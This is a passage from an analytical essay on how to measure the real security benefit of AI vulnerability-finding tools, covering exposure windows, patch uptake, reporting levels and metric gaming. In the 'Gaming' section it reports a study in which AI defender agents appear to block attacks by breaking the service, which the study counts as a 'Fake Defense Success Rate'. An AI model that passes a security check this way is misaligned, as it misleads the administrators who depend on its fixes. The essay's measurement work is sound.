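Faghani also argues that organisations shouldn't judge AI security by the number of flaws it finds. He suggests four other metrics: validated findings fixed, reduction in exposure time, reduction in blast radius, and risk removed, weighted by criticality. The blast radius is how far an attacker can spread from the first machine. The formula for V accounts for blast radius only if the weight includes both the probability of a break-in and the damage it can do.

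Faghani defines the exposure window for a flaw as the time it takes to fix minus the time attackers need to build a reliable exploit, with a minimum of zero. If a fix takes 40 days and an exploit takes 30, the window is 10 days. If AI makes attackers three times as fast, the exploit is ready on day 10 and the window grows to 30 days. Faghani weights each window by how exploitable the flaw is and how critical the system is, and increases the total when a team has more reports than it can sort properly. The result measures the exposure an organisation still has. Measuring the exposure an AI tool removed would require calculating the total twice, with and without the tool.

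Sistany proposes a simpler ratio called release coverage, the share of known flaws that a vendor fixes before shipping a product. A flaw counts as known once someone has confirmed it and removed duplicates. Workarounds don't count as fixes, and vendors should list them separately. No vendor publishes this figure, but a customer could ask for it before buying.

Pesoli and colleagues list 16 things that an AI bug-hunting campaign should report at a minimum, including the numbers of raw, deduplicated, submitted and accepted findings, the hours people spent on validation and review, and the cost of failed runs. They illustrate the need for these figures with an early Firefox campaign, in which Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If checking a report took an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would have cost $255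 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, which could easily exceed the cost of running the model. The list covers the start of the chain very well, but it stops at the status of the patch and its tests and omits installation.

The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls a plain percentage of vulnerabilities patched "not actionable", because if 10 per cent of machines are unpatched, they could be the least important or the most important. Its sample table groups results by the importance of the flaw and of the machine, and gives the share patched by the deadline and the mean and median times to patch. In the table's invented figures, an organisation patches 95.2 per cent of its most important machines on time for critical flaws, but only 64.7 per cent of its least important machines for minor ones. An organisation using this table should take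 the times from a survival curve, which also counts machines still unpatched, not from completed patches alone.

#### Whether defenders are winning

Healey and Jain (2025) ask in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* whether defenders as a whole are gaining on attackers. They define winning as a lasting shift in advantage away from attackers, and sort existing statistics under three headings.

| Heading | What defenders would expect if they were winning | What Healey and Jain found |
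|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers need harder methods, and defenders detect them sooner | Time to detect and remove intruders fell from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen |
| Vulnerability | Flaws are less severe, and attackers can't reuse old ones for years | Applications without a common serious web flaw rose from 32 to 52 per cent in about five years |
| Consequence | Fewer incidents and smaller losses | Median losses per incident were about 15 times higher than in 2008 |

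In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) calls Healey and Jain's framework the first to measure how everyone is doing collectively. Healey told him that trends matter more than specific figures and that the project should start with data companies already publish. Healey and Jain plan a fuller catalogue of indicators, followed by an annual report.

Some of the framework's indicators could mean the opposite of what they suggest. It counts the fall in average time to exploit up to 2023 as a positive sign, because faster patching may be forcing attackers to hurry. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, treats the further fall since then as a danger that defenders must keep pace with. The figure alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. The framework also counts a fall in the age of exploited flaws as good news, although a surge in new CVEs can lower that age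 too.

The framework is useful for checking large claims about V. If AI companies together reported that they had prevented a great many break-ins, but incidents from unpatched flaws kept rising, their estimates of S₀ or the weights would need to be rechecked. The framework can't show which tool produced a result.

### Three levels of reporting

Nobody can calculate V for a model on its release day, and no single organisation has all the data. A practical approach is to report results separately at three levels.

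Laboratory tests of defensive AI should report verified fixes, measured as the share of flaws for which the AI wrote a patch that passed testing. *CWE-bench* (2026) is a good example of what to require. Agents have to find and repair unlabelled flaws in real projects, and a patch counts only if it blocks the exploit and preserves the program's behaviour. The researchers published 100 tasks and kept another 150 private to test future models.

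Whether attackers or defenders seem to be ahead can depend on what counts as a successful defence. In the 23 matches between teams of AI agents, defenders patched flaws about twice as often as attackers broke in. *Certifying Ghosts* notes that this lead was no longer statistically significant once a defence also had to keep the server available or keep every intruder out. The choice of system also matters. In the five nonpublic environments tested by Heldt and colleagues, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three.

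The main figure for a pilot is the share of reports that led to a fix the upstream maintainer accepted, given alongside the number of fixes already in a release and the hours maintainers spent. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, from the security company SRLabs, argues that the number of reported flaws is not a useful measure of impact if the fixes miss releases or the maintainers disagree about severity.

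Field results should include the share of installations fixed after 30, 90 and 365 days for each type of system, the exposure-days avoided, and the estimate of what would have happened without the tool.

#### Who can observe what

| Level | The AI's developer | An independent evaluator | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Every run, including failures | Results on its own private tasks | Results that others share |
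| Pilot | The reports it sent, and fixes in public code | A sample of reports, if the developer allows it | Very little before an attack |
| Field | Its own systems, and customers who share data | Servers that internet scans can reach | Machines at its own agencies |

An AI developer knows how many findings its model produced and how many it reported, but it usually cannot see the machines that run the software. Companies whose programs update themselves can track installations, as Mozilla could by counting how many copies of Firefox have a particular version. A developer working with such companies could ask them for uptake figures, which they could share without revealing how a flaw works.

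An evaluator can test patches on private tasks and scan the internet for servers, but it needs the developer's help to see unpublished reports. The evaluator should choose which reports to sample, since a developer could otherwise pick projects where the fixes went well.

Governments can best see whether fixes are installed, though only on some machines. US agencies must report the status of their vulnerabilities automatically through a federal dashboard, according to Executive Gov. Sistany adds that agencies unable to do so must file reports by hand every two weeks. CISA scans agencies' systems from outside and requires them to confirm their internet addresses every quarter. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, makes its new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory from 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). CISA could match the dashboard's data to CVE records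 that credit an AI tool and plot a survival curve for AI-found flaws on federal machines.

Governments know much less about what vendors have found in their own products. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required vendors to report actively exploited flaws, with a first warning within 24 hours. Sistany points out that a vendor that finds a flaw internally and decides not to fix it does not have to report it under the Act until attackers use it. The Act does not require vendors to fix flaws until December 2027.

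### Objections and replies

#### Slow users

Laboratory results are the right ones for comparing models, since a developer could fairly object if a model scored badly because a hospital took a year to update its scanners. A government estimating how much AI has protected hospitals needs the field results, including those from hospitals that are slow to update.

Evaluators can also compare field results with the uptake expected for each type of system. Suppose tool A found flaws in network devices, where estimated 90-day uptake is 15 to 35 per cent, and tool B found flaws in self-updating programs, where it is 75 to 97 per cent. B still closed more exposures, but its 60 per cent uptake is well below the expected range, while A's 30 per cent is near the top of its range.

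AI can also help with part of the delay in installing fixes. Sistany argues that most of the effort goes into checking what a change might break, backporting it to older versions, and scheduling releases and upgrades. He thinks research on predicting breakage and automating backports gets far less attention than research on writing patches, though he knows of no published breakdown of the effort involved. If developers got credit only for finding flaws, they would have little reason to work on these problems.

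#### Late data

If a maintainer takes 60 days to release a fix, the first 90-day uptake figure comes five months after the report. By then, the developer may have released a newer model. Some earlier results can stand in for the slow ones.

| Slow result | Early indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed upstream after 90 days | Reports the maintainer has judged valid after two weeks | A maintainer may agree with a report and have no time to act |
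| Fixes available to users | Merged fixes that are already in a release | Projects have very different release schedules |
| Uptake after a year | Uptake after 30 days, for the same type of system | Some machines may never get the fix |
| Attacks prevented | Share of machines fixed when the first exploit appears | Most flaws never have a known attack |

Early reports can also include a forecast. If tool B's 70 fixes had just come out and were all in server software, the estimated 90-day uptake of 35 to 65 per cent would close 245,000 to 455,000 exposures. The developer would publish that range as a forecast and replace it with the measured figure three months later. Comparing the two would show whether the developer's forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

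#### Secrecy

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the VulnCheck dispute, points out that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the flaw never appears in Anthropic's ledger. Any public measure will therefore miss some of the benefit, perhaps most of it.

Most of the missing figures could be published without revealing any flaw. A partner could state that its engineers confirmed 400 flaws in June and fixed 310 within 90 days, and that the fixes were on 70 per cent of installations by December. Pesoli and colleagues suggest publishing totals for a whole campaign, without exploit details or private prompts. Heldt and colleagues withheld the code, exploits and patches behind their tests but released anonymised results and the scripts that recompute their tables. These methods let outsiders check the arithmetic, but not whether the underlying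 records are complete.

Someone independent has to see the records to check that. Sistany warns that a legal duty triggered by knowing about a flaw would encourage companies to look for flaws less. He argues that the federal dashboard avoids this because it collects findings independently of an agency's decisions about repairs, so an agency that stopped looking would be noticed. For vendors, he suggests using an auditor, a certification scheme or a contract term to give a third party access to findings before the vendor edits them, though no such arrangement exists yet.

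#### Gaming

A company can raise Sistany's ratio by scanning less of its code. If it finds 100 flaws in a release and fixes 60, its coverage is 60 per cent. For the next release, which also has 100 flaws, it scans less, finds 65 and fixes 52. Its coverage rises to 80 per cent, although the product now ships with 48 flaws instead of 40. Sistany would require companies to publish, alongside the ratio, what they scanned and how. V is harder to inflate this way because it adds up the exposure removed, and 52 fixes remove less exposure than 60 similar ones.

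A developer could inflate V by splitting one flaw into several reports, claiming that nobody else would ever have found a flaw, or exaggerating the number of installations. An independent evaluator should therefore remove duplicates and estimate S₀ and N. A developer could also raise V by favouring very popular software that updates itself. That would often be a good choice, but a tool used only on browsers would neglect the servers and devices that stay vulnerable longest.

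An AI can also stop an attack by breaking the program. *RvB* (2026), a study in which attacking and defending agents take turns, reports how often this happens as the "Fake Defense Success Rate". If an attack fails on 70 of 100 test cases, but the patch broke the service in 15 of those 70, the true success rate is 55 per cent and the fake one is 15 per cent. Administrators may also remove a patch that breaks their software, so field measurements should check that the fix is still installed months later.

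The most serious problem arises when people use fix counts to judge software. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes a choice between two aircraft. One mechanic reports no problems after a long checklist, and the other has ten years of notes on everything she has repaired. The piece argues that a record of repairs can be a sign of care, and that engineers who are punished for admitting mistakes will stop admitting them. V should therefore measure the AI tool's contribution and never rank projects by how many flaws they had.

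The same article suggests measuring how often a project repeats its mistakes. If libmoth's team receives ten reports, and three describe a type of flaw the project has had before, the repeat rate is 30 per cent. If a tool's fixes keep raising this rate, the tool may be patching individual errors when the project needs a safer way to calculate image sizes.

#### The case for counting findings

Validated findings remain a better measure of what a model can do than installed fixes. A model that finds 1,000 real flaws is probably better at finding flaws than one that finds 100 in the same code, whether or not anyone installs the fixes.

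Finding counts can also help estimate how many flaws remain. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, from a company that runs bug bounty programmes, gives a hypothetical system that finds 800 flaws in one pass and 720 more in an equal second pass. If each pass catches the same share of the remaining flaws, that share must be 10 per cent, because the catch fell by a tenth. The code therefore started with 8,000 flaws:

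800² / (800 − 720) = 8,000

The estimate is very sensitive to the second count. If the second pass had found 760 flaws, the estimate would be 16,000. The actual estimate is also probably too low, because the easiest flaws are found first, which leaves harder ones for later passes.

This estimate matters for the risk weight. Sistany recalls Eric Rescorla's 2004 argument that if software has a great many flaws, removing one hardly reduces what an attacker can find. In code with 8,000 flaws, fixing 60 leaves 7,940, and the chance that an attacker would have picked one of those 60 is small. Calculating the value of a fix therefore requires counts of the flaws found, and developers should keep publishing them.

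Counts of flaws found are still a poor measure of defence. An attacker with the same model can find the same flaws, so a high count shows how useful the model could be to both sides. Pesoli and colleagues note that counts can also overstate capability if they include known bugs that the model was pointed towards. They also dismiss a bug's age as a sign of quality, since a 20-year-old bug may be in code that attackers can't reach. According to SRLabs, teams that receive many automated reports start trying to reduce the number coming in, whatever the underlying risk. Rewarding AI developers for the number of reports would add to that pressure.

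Sistany's conclusion is about where to spend additional money, so his argument is a reason to doubt the value of a fifth scanner but not to go without scanners altogether.

#### Prevention and detection

An AI that stops a programmer from writing the faulty multiplication protects libmoth's users better than one that finds it six years later. In the formula, S₁ would be zero from the start. But there would be no record of the flaw to count. The best available evidence is indirect, such as the number of flaws that the same scan finds in each new release before and after a team adopts the tool.

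The formula does handle the opposite case, in which a company's AI assistant writes a flaw that its AI scanner later finds. Without either tool, the flaw would not have existed, so S₀ is zero and the pair has a negative value for as long as any machine was exposed, even though the scanner looks useful on its own. Companies that sell both kinds of tool should report the combined result.

Detection is a larger omission. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that 31 per cent of breaches begin with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. The rest begin in other ways, such as stolen passwords and phishing. CrowdStrike sells detection services, so it benefits from this argument, but the argument is sound, because most breaches in Verizon's data could still have happened even if every machine had received every fix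 immediately.

Adding detection to V would give misleading results. Suppose an AI monitoring tool stops half of all break-ins before they do any harm, and w measures harmful break-ins. Then w halves whether or not the vulnerability-finding tool is used, and V halves too, even though the same machines got the same fixes on the same days. Detection needs a separate measure, such as how long intruders stay in a network before someone removes them.
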